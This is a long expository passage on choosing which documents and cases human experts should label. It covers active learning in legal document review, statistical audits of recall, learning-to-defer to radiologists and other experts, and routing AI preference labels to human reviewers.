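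1. The lawyers supply a seed document. This can be a relevant document they already have or a short text based on the other side's request.
2. The software draws 100 random documents that nobody has reviewed and provisionally labels them "not relevant".
3. It trains a classifier on the seed, the documents reviewed so far and the 100 provisional examples, then discards the provisional labels.
4. It ranks the unreviewed documents by score, and a lawyer labels the top batch. The first batch is a single document.
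5. The software adds the lawyer's labels to the training set, increases the batch size by a tenth (rounded up), and returns to step 2 with a new random 100.
6. The lawyers stop when they have found enough relevant documents.

The early batches contain one, two and three documents, so the classifier can learn from almost every decision. The batches grow because retraining after each document would take too long on a large collection.

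The provisional labels give the classifier presumed irrelevant documents to compare with its one relevant document, without lawyers having to spend time finding them by hand. If 0.5% of the collection is relevant, all 100 random documents will be irrelevant, and so correctly labeled, about 60% of the time. If 10% is relevant, about ten of the labels will be wrong, but relevant documents are then so common that even a badly trained classifier should find some.

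These labels make the method semi-supervised because they let the classifier train on documents nobody has reviewed. Unlike pseudo-labels, they come from the assumption that most documents are irrelevant, and they last for only one round. A wrong label therefore has little chance to reinforce itself, unlike the false "benign" label on the missed tumour. When Cormack and Grossman tried 1,000 provisionally labelled documents instead of 100, results appeared to get worse.

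AutoTAR sends lawyers the documents most likely to be relevant, a practice called relevance feedback. This is almost the reverse of entropy-based selection, which picks the documents the model is least certain about. With AutoTAR, a lawyer therefore reads every document before it is handed over and can catch the model's false alarms. Relevant documents that the model confidently scores as irrelevant stay at the bottom of the ranking.

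Cormack and Grossman tested AutoTAR on 211 topics, including legal requests and news subjects, using stored labels in place of a live reviewer. On four legal requests used for development, it reached 75% recall after 2,400 to 8,300 documents when a search engine supplied the seed. Their earlier version needed 800 to 1,200 more. The choice of seed made little difference, but on a few topics AutoTAR found almost nothing beyond the seed. Cormack and Grossman argue that users would notice such a failure and start again, which is plausible unless the lawyers expect to find little.

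Letting people help choose the documents has not clearly improved on this. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest discuss a 2016 evaluation in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 and two human-assisted methods scored 0.67 and 0.51. Each score is the value of recall and precision at the point where the two are equal. They examine whether chance and other differences between the teams could explain the gap.

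### Reading 2% of the documents or all of them

The 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack compared assisted review with exhaustive manual review, using data from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). TREC is an annual evaluation of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents matching mock legal requests. For each request, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal against those labels to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision.

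Grossman and Cormack scored both the assisted reviews and the original manual labels against the same corrected labels. They then estimated how the manual reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Each cell gives recall, then precision, as percentages.

| Request | Manual reviewers | Assisted review | Manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 77.8 / 91.2 | 75.6 / 5.0 |
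| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3 / 88.4 | 79.9 / 26.7 |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5 / 69.2 | 25.2 / 12.5 |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2 / 84.4 | 36.9 / 25.5 |
| Football and betting on it | Professionals | 76.1 / 90.7 | 79.0 / 89.0 |
| Average | | 76.7 / 84.7 | 59.3 / 31.7 |

People in the assisted reviews read 1.9% of the documents on average. The difference in average precision was far too large to be explained by chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the conclusion that assisted review achieves similar recall and higher precision with much less reading.

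Four of the five assisted reviews used active learning. For the request about destroying documents, a company called H5 used many precise search queries instead. On the other four requests, assisted review averaged 76.9% recall and manual review 64.9%, but the whole advantage comes from the forecasts request. Without it, manual review averaged slightly higher recall, at 78.2% compared with 73.7% for assisted review (calculations from the table).

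Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these misses to be plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email about unpaid fantasy football dues in a search for documents about football. They attributed another 31% to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4% debatable.

Grossman and Cormack's choice of teams is open to objection. They studied two of the eleven participating teams because they expected those two to do best, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The precision result remained significant after they corrected for choosing from eleven. Still, the study shows what a well-run assisted review can achieve, and an average commercial product may do worse.

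Another weakness is in the scoring, because teams could consult the senior lawyer during their searches, and the same lawyer then decided the correct answers on appeal. Manual reviewers had only written guidelines, although these were more detailed than the teams' instructions. Grossman and Cormack argue that the comparison probably made manual review look better than it was, because some of the reviewers' mistakes were never appealed and their samples contained an unusually high share of relevant documents.

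Researchers also disagree about whether inconsistent labels are mistakes. Grossman and Cormack, in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, attribute most inconsistency to human error. The e-Discovery Team blog post *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) cites other researchers who consider relevance inherently fuzzy. If they are right, some of the "missed" documents only show that two people judged relevance differently.

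US courts accepted the technology quickly. In a 2012 opinion in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck called computer-assisted review "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases", according to *Generative AI*, an article by the software vendor Decover. The opinion cites the 2011 study, according to Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*. Decover says the case involved an older kind of the technology, which learned from a fixed sample of documents and did not choose further ones for review.

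### Which documents should train the model

In their 2014 paper *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman compared three ways of choosing training documents. Continuous active learning kept sending reviewers the documents with the highest scores. Simple active learning sent them the documents the model was most uncertain about, stopped training at some point, and then had reviewers read down the final ranking. Simple passive learning did the same but trained on random documents.

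The study simulated eight reviews, four based on the TREC requests and four on real legal matters. Stored decisions from earlier reviews replaced a fallible human reviewer. Every method used the same learning algorithm and added documents in batches of 1,000. The table shows how many thousands of documents people had to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall.

| Task | Relevant share of collection | Highest scores, continuously | Most uncertain, then ranking | Random, then ranking |
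|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Uncertainty selection almost matches the continuous method here because the last two columns assume that reviewers stopped training at the best moment, which they could know only in hindsight. On the prepaid deals request, uncertainty selection needed 7,000 documents if training stopped after 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000. Training never stops in the continuous method, so reviewers don't have to choose when to end it, though lawyers still have to decide when to stop reading.

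Some lawyers and vendors insisted on random training documents, fearing that keyword searches would bias the model and hide whole classes of relevant material. Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples miss rare types too. Suppose a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none of those would be relevant. The model might then learn to ignore spreadsheets.

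On the forecasts request, starting the continuous method with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results increased the number of documents to be read from 6,000 to 637,000, because only two of the 1,000 were relevant. This is good evidence against choosing training documents at random, at least when relevant documents are rare. It is not evidence about whether lawyers need a random sample to measure what the review missed.

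The simulation has other limits. For the TREC requests, the simulated reviewer's decisions came from an earlier project that used continuous active learning, which might favour that method. Independent assessors supplied the final answers, however. For the four legal matters, the simulation treated the documents that the lawyers eventually handed over as the correct answers, so it counted any relevant document that the original review missed as irrelevant. The Amsterdam welfare case below has the same gap, because outcomes are known only for people whom officials investigated.

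### What language models changed

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR for Review, with human reviewers who received their documents from the same vendor's active learning tool. The human team had 24 people, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. Both approaches covered 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. Redgrave deliberately made the task hard, so a mention of opioids or drug promotion was not enough to make a document relevant.

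An independent expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Measured against these labels, the AI tool had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the active learning review had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in review hours.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyse the data and argue that the headline recall figures come from different tasks, because people had filtered the active learning tool's selections but not the AI tool's. When the same reviewers' decisions are used to filter both, recall is 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the AI tool. Without any human filtering, recall is 97.2% for active learning and 88% for the AI tool.

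The unfiltered comparison overstates the advantage of active learning, because the active learning tool had put forward 34,409 documents, or about 76% of the collection, while the AI tool selected roughly 22% (calculated from the published rates). Curves showing recall at each number of selected documents provide better evidence. Within each task, the AI tool's results were inside the sampling error of the active learning curves. A method called S-CAL, trained on 2,000 of the human team's labels, also roughly matched the AI tool. Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL themselves, and the data cover a single legal matter with confidential prompts, so an independent test on other matters would be useful.

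Research on systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question, gives another reason for caution. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tested language models on choosing which papers to include based on their titles and abstracts. As the inclusion threshold became stricter, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.23 while precision rose from 0.12 to 0.50. No threshold met the paper's target of at least 0.95 recall with precision around 0.50.

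A language model can label every document in a collection, so people no longer need to work through a ranked list. But if lawyers read only the documents the model selects, someone still needs to audit the ones it rejects.

### Stopping and checking the discarded documents

Cormack and Grossman left the stopping rule for AutoTAR open. A review that is going well finds many relevant documents at first, then fewer in each batch. They suggest that a clear drop after a productive start probably means the review has found most of the relevant documents, but the drop does not show how many remain.

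Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the model missed by reviewing a random sample of the documents it discarded. They multiply the share of the sample that is relevant by the size of the discard pile. Estimated recall is the number of relevant documents already found divided by the sum of that number and the estimated number missed.

Auditing the discarded documents gets expensive when relevant ones are rare. The TREC prepaid deals request had 2,454 relevant documents among 723,537. If the lawyers stop after reading 6,000, with 75% recall, about 614 relevant documents remain unread, or one in every 1,170 discarded. An audit of 1,000 discarded documents has a 42% chance of finding none of them. If it finds none, the lawyers can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.3% of the discarded documents are relevant. That could still mean 2,150 missed documents and 46%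 recall.

Auditors can use their time better by sampling some groups of documents more heavily than others, provided they record each document's chance of selection. A sampled document that had a one-in-fifty chance then counts as fifty documents. Cormack and Grossman used this weighting, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, to calculate recall in the 2014 study. Later methods add the model's labels to the calculation.

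### A formula for counting what the model missed

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of expert labels with a large set of model predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the idea to audits that check cases more often when the model is uncertain. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) deals with labels produced by language models. For a simple average, the general estimate is

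average over all cases of f + (s/p)(y − f)

where f is the model's label, y is the expert's label, s is 1 if an expert checked the case and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that the case would be checked. For documents, f and y are 1 for "relevant" and 0 for "not relevant".

An unchecked document contributes only the model's label, f. A checked document also contributes the model's error, y − f, where y is the expert's label. This error is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the document's probability of being checked, to account for similar documents nobody checked. Let s be 1 if the document is checked and 0 otherwise. Over many repeated draws, s averages p, so the correction, (y − f)s/p, averages y − f, and adding f gives y. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the model is. If the model labels everything 0, the formula reduces to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

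Suppose a model labels 10,000 documents and marks 1,200 as relevant. Its confidence is high for 9,000 documents and low for 1,000. Experts check random samples from both groups.

| Group | Documents | Checked | Chance of a check (p) | Net relevant documents added | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 180 | 0.02 | 9 | 9 × 50 = 450 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 × 2 = 120 |

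In the confident group, all nine errors are relevant documents that the model discarded. The estimated total is 1,200 + 450 + 120 = 1,770, or an average of 0.177 per document. Checking only the doubtful documents would give 1,320, because it would count no errors in the confident group.

The difference affects the recall estimate. Suppose the net 60 is 80 wrongly discarded documents minus 20 wrongly included ones. Since experts checked half of the doubtful group, about 40 of the model's 1,200 selections are irrelevant and 1,160 are relevant. The model's recall is then 1,160/1,770, or 66%. A lawyer who checked only doubtful documents would calculate 1,160/1,320, or 88%, and might stop searching.

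### How uncertain the estimate is

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between random samples. For the confident group it is

9,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95/180 × 0.98) ≈ 145 documents

where 0.05 is the error rate in the sample and 0.98 allows for the 2% of the group already checked. For the doubtful group the figure is about 14, and the two combine to give 146. The usual 95% interval for the total is therefore about 1,480 to 2,060. With only nine errors behind most of the correction, this interval is rough. An exact calculation for the confident group alone gives between about 210 and 840 missed documents. Even the lower figure rules out treating the group as free of errors.

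The experts in this example would have done better to ignore the model's confidence. Drawing all 680 checks evenly from the 10,000 documents, with the same kind of correction, would have given a standard error of about 92 instead of 146. They made 500 checks in a group with about 200 errors and only 180 in the confident group, which had about 450. If the confident group had contained only nine errors, their original plan would have been better, with a standard error of about 25 compared with 53 for an even draw.

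Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that inaccurate uncertainty scores can make active sampling noisier than drawing cases uniformly at random. They mix the two approaches according to how reliable the scores are, so that the result is never worse than uniform sampling. For a law firm using a model for the first time, starting close to uniform sampling seems sensible.

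Bad predictions can also widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original version of prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the expert labels alone, and adds a weight, λ, to control how much the estimate relies on the model. In the formula above, λf replaces f, so setting λ = 0 removes the model from the estimate and λ = 1 gives the original estimate.

### What the guarantee assumes

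The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that its intervals contained the true value as often as they should. An earlier correction method from 2020 could achieve this only under very strong assumptions, such as a perfect prediction model.

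The method requires every document to have a known chance of selection greater than zero. If reviewers read only from the top of a ranking, the documents at the bottom have no chance of selection, so the formula cannot correct for errors there. The auditors must also read every document selected, including the long or difficult ones. And the model's label for a document must not depend on the expert's label for it, since a model that has already learned the answer would look more accurate than it is.

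The expert labels must also be correct, which may be the hardest condition to meet in legal review. In the Redgrave data, the independent expert called 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents relevant, while the first-line reviewers called about 124 relevant (calculated from the agreement rates published by Cormack and Grossman). An audit's estimate for the whole collection would therefore be roughly 3,300 relevant documents using the expert's labels, or 5,600 using the reviewers' labels. A larger sample would not narrow this gap, because the expert and the reviewers disagree about what counts as relevant.

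An expert may also label the same document differently on different occasions. Cormack and Grossman cite a state archivist who labelled the same records twice. Of the documents he marked as belonging to a category at least once, he marked between 60% and 81% both times, depending on the category. The formula treats the label the expert gives during the audit as correct, and the confidence interval does not include this source of error. An audit can estimate it by having a second expert label some of the same documents without seeing the first expert's answers.

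## Learning from a few expert judgements which cases need an expert

The cases a model is uncertain about are often hard for experts too. If a radiologist can only guess at a blurred shadow on an X-ray, the hospital pays for a reading that doesn't make the answer more reliable. The radiologist also has less time for scans that people read well but the model reads poorly.

A fixed confidence threshold, like the one in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment discussed below, doesn't account for the expert's skill, and neither does a more refined approach that predicts the model's errors directly. In *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a second model on the cases that experts have already labelled, to estimate how likely the first model is to be wrong on a new case. They multiply this estimate by an ordinary active-learning score, so experts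 get cases that are informative and that the first model is likely to mislabel. In simulations with stored labels, the method improved annotation quality over the best earlier method by an average of 0.5% for film reviews and by more than 4.5% for two harder tasks. The simulated expert was always right, but in a hospital the method would send the blurred shadow to the radiologist even if the radiologist was likely to misread it.

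Learning to defer adds a model of the expert and trains a system to decide whether to answer each case itself or pass it to that expert.

### Comparing the expert's chances with the model's

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and asking the expert costs c. If the model has a probability m of being right, leaving the case to it costs 1 − m on average. If the expert has a probability q of being right, sending the case costs (1 − q) + c. Sending it is therefore cheaper when

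q − m > c

The system sends a case only if the expert's predicted chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of asking.

With c = 0.05, a hospital would accept 20 extra readings to avoid one error. A confidence threshold would treat two X-rays alike if the model were 70% confident on both. Suppose one shows the blurred shadow, and the radiologist reads such shadows correctly 72% of the time. The gain is only 2 points, so the model's answer stands. The other shows a condition that the radiologist sees every week and reads correctly 95% of the time. The gain is 25 points, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

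The rule would still not send the missed tumour in the radiology example to an expert. When the model is 95% confident, an expert can improve expected accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, which is too little to justify a reading under this rule, even by a perfect radiologist. If a missed tumour counts as 20 times worse than a false alarm, trusting the model's "benign" label has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, far more than enough to justify a reading. The radiologist would then receive the scan, along with every other scan that the model is 95% sure is benign, which could be most of them.

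The penalty for asking an expert is hard to set in practice. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to it can make earlier methods send people every case or none. In the paper's method, the developer instead sets a target for the share of cases the model should decide alone, and training adds a penalty based on the squared shortfall whenever the share falls below that target. The system can also choose among several experts, and can either hand a case over to one or combine that expert's answer with its own. With three experts, it has seven options, including deciding alone.

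They tested it on simulated experts and on real annotators, including three pathologists who were right on 88%, 91% and 99% of colon slides. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same workload. Their method builds a consensus from the experts' labels and the model's predictions, so it does not need true labels for training. This is useful where no definitive diagnosis exists, but the method would underrate an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong.

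### A dozen labels from one radiologist

The deferral rule needs a value of q for every case, and a system can learn it only from the expert's own record. Many learning-to-defer methods therefore require the expert to label the entire training set, in addition to the true labels that train the model. A hospital would have to repeat this for each new radiologist. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, reduce the requirement to a few labels per class, in three steps:

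1. They train an embedding model on the true labels of all the training images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
2. They train a predictor of expertise on these lists. For each image that the expert has labelled, the target is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. On the remaining images the predictor learns from its own guesses, using FixMatch or a related semi-supervised method.
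3. The predictor guesses whether the expert would have been right on each remaining image. If so, the software records the true label as the expert's answer. If not, it records a different label at random.

An ordinary learning-to-defer method then trains on both the real answers and the artificial ones, or pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels describe the expert's skill, so a wrong one may send a case to the model instead of the expert, or the reverse, but it does not directly train the model on a false diagnosis.

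Hemmer and colleagues tried this with three deferral methods. One compares the two confidences, as in the rule above, and the others train the classifier to take the deferral decision into account. In the first dataset, CIFAR-100, the system sorted small photographs into 20 classes. Of the two simulated experts, one was always right on 90 of the 100 subclasses and the other on 60.

The second dataset had 2,350 chest X-rays with a real radiologist's answers about airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. A panel of three radiologists supplied the true labels. With six expert labels per class (120 photographs or 12 X-rays), the deferral methods reached about 99% of the accuracy they achieved when the expert labelled every training image. They were also more accurate than either the expert or the classifier alone.

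Twelve X-rays give little evidence of where a radiologist goes wrong, because one who is right 90% of the time would make only about one mistake in twelve. Hemmer and colleagues scored the predictor of expertise with a blend of precision and recall that favours precision. On the X-rays, the FixMatch version scored about 93 out of 100 with 12 labels and 92 with 500. By the same formula, a predictor that always answered "right" would also score about 92 for a radiologist who is right 90% of the time. The predictor may therefore have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right.

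The evidence is better for the weaker simulated expert. With 120 labels, the predictor scored 84 for this expert, while always answering "right" would score about 74 even if the expert were right 70% of the time. But simulated experts are designed to have fixed strengths, which real experts may not have.

The method also reduces only the number of expert judgements needed. It still requires the true answer for every training image, so the medical regulator, with 200 labelled complaints out of 10,000, could not use it on the rest. Fairness is another concern. Hemmer and colleagues found no evidence that artificial answers systematically widen gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. The gap between men and women narrowed with two of the three methods, but the gap between age groups widened with all three, by an average of 0.8 to 2.6 points.

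### Experts who join later

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, extend the approach to experts who were not part of the training. They train one model for a whole group of experts. The model condenses a small set of each expert's past cases, each with the image, the true label and the expert's label, into a numerical profile. A predictor then uses the profile to estimate whether that expert would label a new image correctly. When a new expert arrives, 50 past cases are enough to compute a profile, and the system adjusts its deferrals without retraining.

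All ten experts in the tests were simulated. On the two datasets with ten classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. On CIFAR-10, with 100 training labels per expert, the system was right about 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the experts alone and 76.3% for the classifier alone. On traffic signs, with 86 labels, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the experts and 74.8% for the classifier. Ramgolam and colleagues report that about 50 labels per expert closed most of the gap to a system trained on complete expert labels.

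The classifier was deliberately weak, because a strong one would be nearly perfect on these images, leaving little reason to defer cases to an expert. The size of the gains is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital with a good classifier could expect.

Ramgolam and colleagues warn that the first labels must be clean, meaning that the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image. Because the set is so small, even a little noise can do disproportionate damage. The simulated experts are consistent by construction, but the state archivist in the previous section, who labelled the same records differently on two occasions, would not meet this condition.

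The method also depends on the experts being good enough. When each simulated expert could identify only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the two versions that use profiles lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 3.6 points, and two simpler versions lowered it by about 12. The system presumably overestimated the experts' accuracy, since otherwise it would have classified the images they were likely to get wrong instead of passing them on.

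Some tasks have no true label to check an expert against. *SimLabel*, by Zhang, Lian and colleagues, predicts what each annotator would answer rather than whether the answer would be right. Ten graduate students labelled the emotions in video clips, and each left between 76% and 91% of the clips unlabelled. SimLabel measures how much more often each pair of students agrees than they would by chance. It then fills in a student's missing label with a weighted average of its predictions for the other students, giving the most weight to those who agree with that student most often.

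The software adds confident guesses to the dataset as if the student had given those answers, then recalculates the similarities. This could make the students look more alike than they are, since each filled-in answer comes from models of the other students. A similar model for radiologists could predict that two of them would disagree about a scan, but not which would be right, so it could not supply the q in the deferral rule.

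### Choosing the cases that reveal a doctor's skill

Hemmer and colleagues randomly chose which cases the expert would label and left a better selection method to future work. *ActiveHAI*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, selects these cases actively, but for a system in which the doctor diagnoses every case and the software combines the doctor's answer with the AI's. Because the system doesn't divide cases between the AI and the doctor, it saves the doctor no reading time once it is in use.

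The software combines the doctor's label with the AI's prediction by multiplying probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor labels a colon slide "adenoma", while the AI gives 63% to a serrated lesion and 31% to adenoma. A module trained on the doctor's past answers converts the doctor's label into probabilities of 66% for adenoma and 21% for a serrated lesion. The products are 0.31 × 0.66 = 0.205 for adenoma and 0.63 × 0.21 = 0.132 for a serrated lesion. After these and the product for normal tissue are rescaled to sum to 100%, adenoma has the highest probability, at 59%, so the final answer matches the doctor's label.

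Training this module takes three to eight labels per diagnosis. For each diagnosis, the software draws 100 random cases and estimates how strongly a correct answer from the doctor would point to the true diagnosis. It sorts the cases by how far that estimate is from 50% and asks the doctor to label some from the middle of the list. An uncertainty rule would instead pick the cases nearest 50%, but Zhao and colleagues found that cases at either end of the list were less useful than typical ones.

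The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the number of labels given per diagnosis. The doctors' answers were simulated for the childhood diseases and real for the other two tasks.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Combined, 3 random labels | Combined, 3 selected labels | Combined, 8 random labels | Combined, 8 selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood diseases (weakest of three simulated doctors) | 65.8 | 68.8 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
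| Diabetic eye disease | 51.8 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Colon slides | 64.7 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from combining the two answers. Selecting the cases added one or two points with three labels and at most one with eight, less than the standard deviation between runs in every row. The advertised gain of 16.3% over doctors is relative. For eye disease, the average gain was about 7.6 percentage points, which Zhao and colleagues report as 14.8%. They left one type of cancer out of the colon task because the pathologist was almost always right about it, so the AI could add nothing. Leaving it out is reasonable for studying collaboration, but it makes the results less representative of ordinary work.

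### Finding the AI labels that people should correct

Developers of language models also have to decide which cases humans should label. They often train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response labelled. Human labels are expensive, while labels from another AI are cheap but less reliable.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having an AI model, such as GPT-4o, label every pair. They train a reward model, which gives each response a score, on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the response that the AI rejected from the score of the one it preferred. If the difference is d, the reward model's probability that the AI chose correctly is

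1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A difference of 3 gives 95%, a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of −1 gives 27%. The reward model learned from all the AI's labels, so a low or negative difference means the label on this pair conflicts with the pattern in the other labels.

People label a batch of pairs with low differences. For pairs at the bottom of the ranking, where the conflict is strongest, the software reverses the AI's label without asking anyone. The next reward model trains on the human labels, which the software repeats to give them more weight, and on the AI labels for pairs with high differences. The software leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels in between. Xu and colleagues repeat this process for several rounds on a random quarter of the data, then use the final reward model to label the full dataset.

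People labelled 6% of the pairs in a dataset of assistant conversations and 7% in a dataset of summaries. The reward model's agreement with human labels on test data rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

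| Labels used in training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

It is surprising that the selected set beat the all-human labels, since its human labels came from the same stored data. Xu and colleagues suggest that their filtering removed noisy and biased human labels. That may be true, but their accuracy figures treat the same dataset's human labels as correct. An AI judge's preferences are also weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

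Selection probably explains only part of the advantage over random choice. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated human labels nor filtered AI labels, accuracy on conversations rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline used AI labels for all the remaining pairs, so both the lack of filtering and the choice of pairs may have lowered its accuracy.

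A reward model trained on the AI's labels can find inconsistent labels more easily than consistent mistakes. If the AI always preferred the longer response, the reward model would learn the same preference and give those labels high differences. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the high-scoring pairs to catch a serious mismatch with users' preferences. But the check covers less than 0.1% of the data, so it could miss a mistake confined to one type of prompt.

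Their method also doesn't model the human. It looks for pairs the AI probably got wrong and assumes a person will get them right, though people may disagree about many of them. Predicting who will judge better is harder, and learned routers did badly on safety tasks in 2026 tests that a later section covers.

### Disagreement between two models

A system can run two models on each case and send people the cases on which the models disagree, which requires no record of the expert's work. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages patients had written to an online medical service. Each model assigned a message to self-care, a routine appointment, urgent review by a clinician, or emergency care. If two models agreed, the system accepted their answer, and otherwise it sent the message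 to a person.

Across five pairs of models, people would have received 32% to 43% of the messages. The best single model in each pair scored 0.46 or 0.48 on macro-F1, a measure that gives all four categories equal weight. With people deciding the cases where the models disagreed, the scores rose to between 0.66 and 0.71. Zhou and Li did not use live reviewers for this step and assumed that people would correctly label every message they received, so the higher scores are upper limits.

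The answers accepted without review are the larger problem. The pair of models that was most accurate when it agreed did so on 64% of the 300 messages and was right on 59.9% of those. Even with perfect reviewers, about 77 messages would be labelled wrongly (calculated from the published rates). Agreement was fairly reliable for self-care, but when two models agreed on "urgent", they were right only about a quarter of the time. Most of those errors probably exaggerated the urgency, because the models seldom rated a message as less serious than it was. If so, these errors would waste clinicians' time more often than they endangered patients.

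Zhou and Li recommend that people review every urgent or emergency label, even when the models agree. They suggest that services consider accepting the models' shared label without review only when it is self-care, and auditing those cases. The models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may make fewer shared mistakes. The reference labels are also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages first and two researchers, rather than clinicians, then revised 38% of its labels.

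Like the disagreement rule for medical images, disagreement between models cannot reveal a mistake that both models make. It also does not show whether a clinician could do better. For example, if a message omits how long the pain has lasted, the models may disagree and the clinician may also have to guess.

### Experts who know that the model deferred

Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate an expert's skill from labels the expert gave while working alone. Once the system is running, the expert may know that the model deferred a case and may behave differently as a result. Suppose the radiologist who reads a familiar condition correctly 95% of the time becomes hesitant about deferred scans, and their accuracy drops to 74%. The gain over the model then falls from 25 points to 4, which is below the 5 points needed to justify sending the scan.

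Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people do change. Their participants looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system used a simple deferral rule, handing an image to a person when the model's score fell within a certain range. That range was chosen to raise overall accuracy as much as possible within a limit on how many images could be handed over. On past data, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. Always choosing correctly between the volunteer and the model would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

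Each participant judged 80 images on which the model had deferred. They saw no message for 20 images, a notice that the model had deferred for 20, the model's prediction for 20, and both the notice and the prediction for 20. The message significantly affected accuracy, and participants did better when told only that the model had deferred. Estimates from people working alone would therefore have understated what people could contribute here.

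The harm from showing predictions may be partly due to the study's design. Bondi and colleagues balanced the 80 images so that the model was right on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. The participants had just practised on ten examples, nine of which the model got right, so they had some reason to trust it too much. Still, a model is likely to be unreliable on the cases it defers, so hiding its predictions on those cases loses little useful information.

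Good wording is a less convincing solution in medicine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI withheld some of its predictions and left clinicians to judge those conditions themselves. Withholding reduced the overall harm from relying on wrong predictions, but the clinicians missed more conditions that were present, even though they had to confirm beforehand that the AI was making no prediction either way about the withheld conditions. Some of them may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

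Clinicians new to AI did worse when the system withheld its predictions, but those with experience of AI did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that training would remove the effect. Rather than rely on training, a hospital could estimate each expert's skill from labels given under the same deferral message that the live system displays. If a few dozen labels are enough, it could feasibly repeat the estimate as staff get used to the system.

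## What happens when experts see the model's suggested label

Many labelling tools show the expert the model's answer. This can save time, because confirming an answer is usually faster than working one out. But an expert who has seen the model's label may repeat its mistakes. The new labels then don't correct those mistakes, and they make the model look more accurate than it is.

### A short list of likely labels

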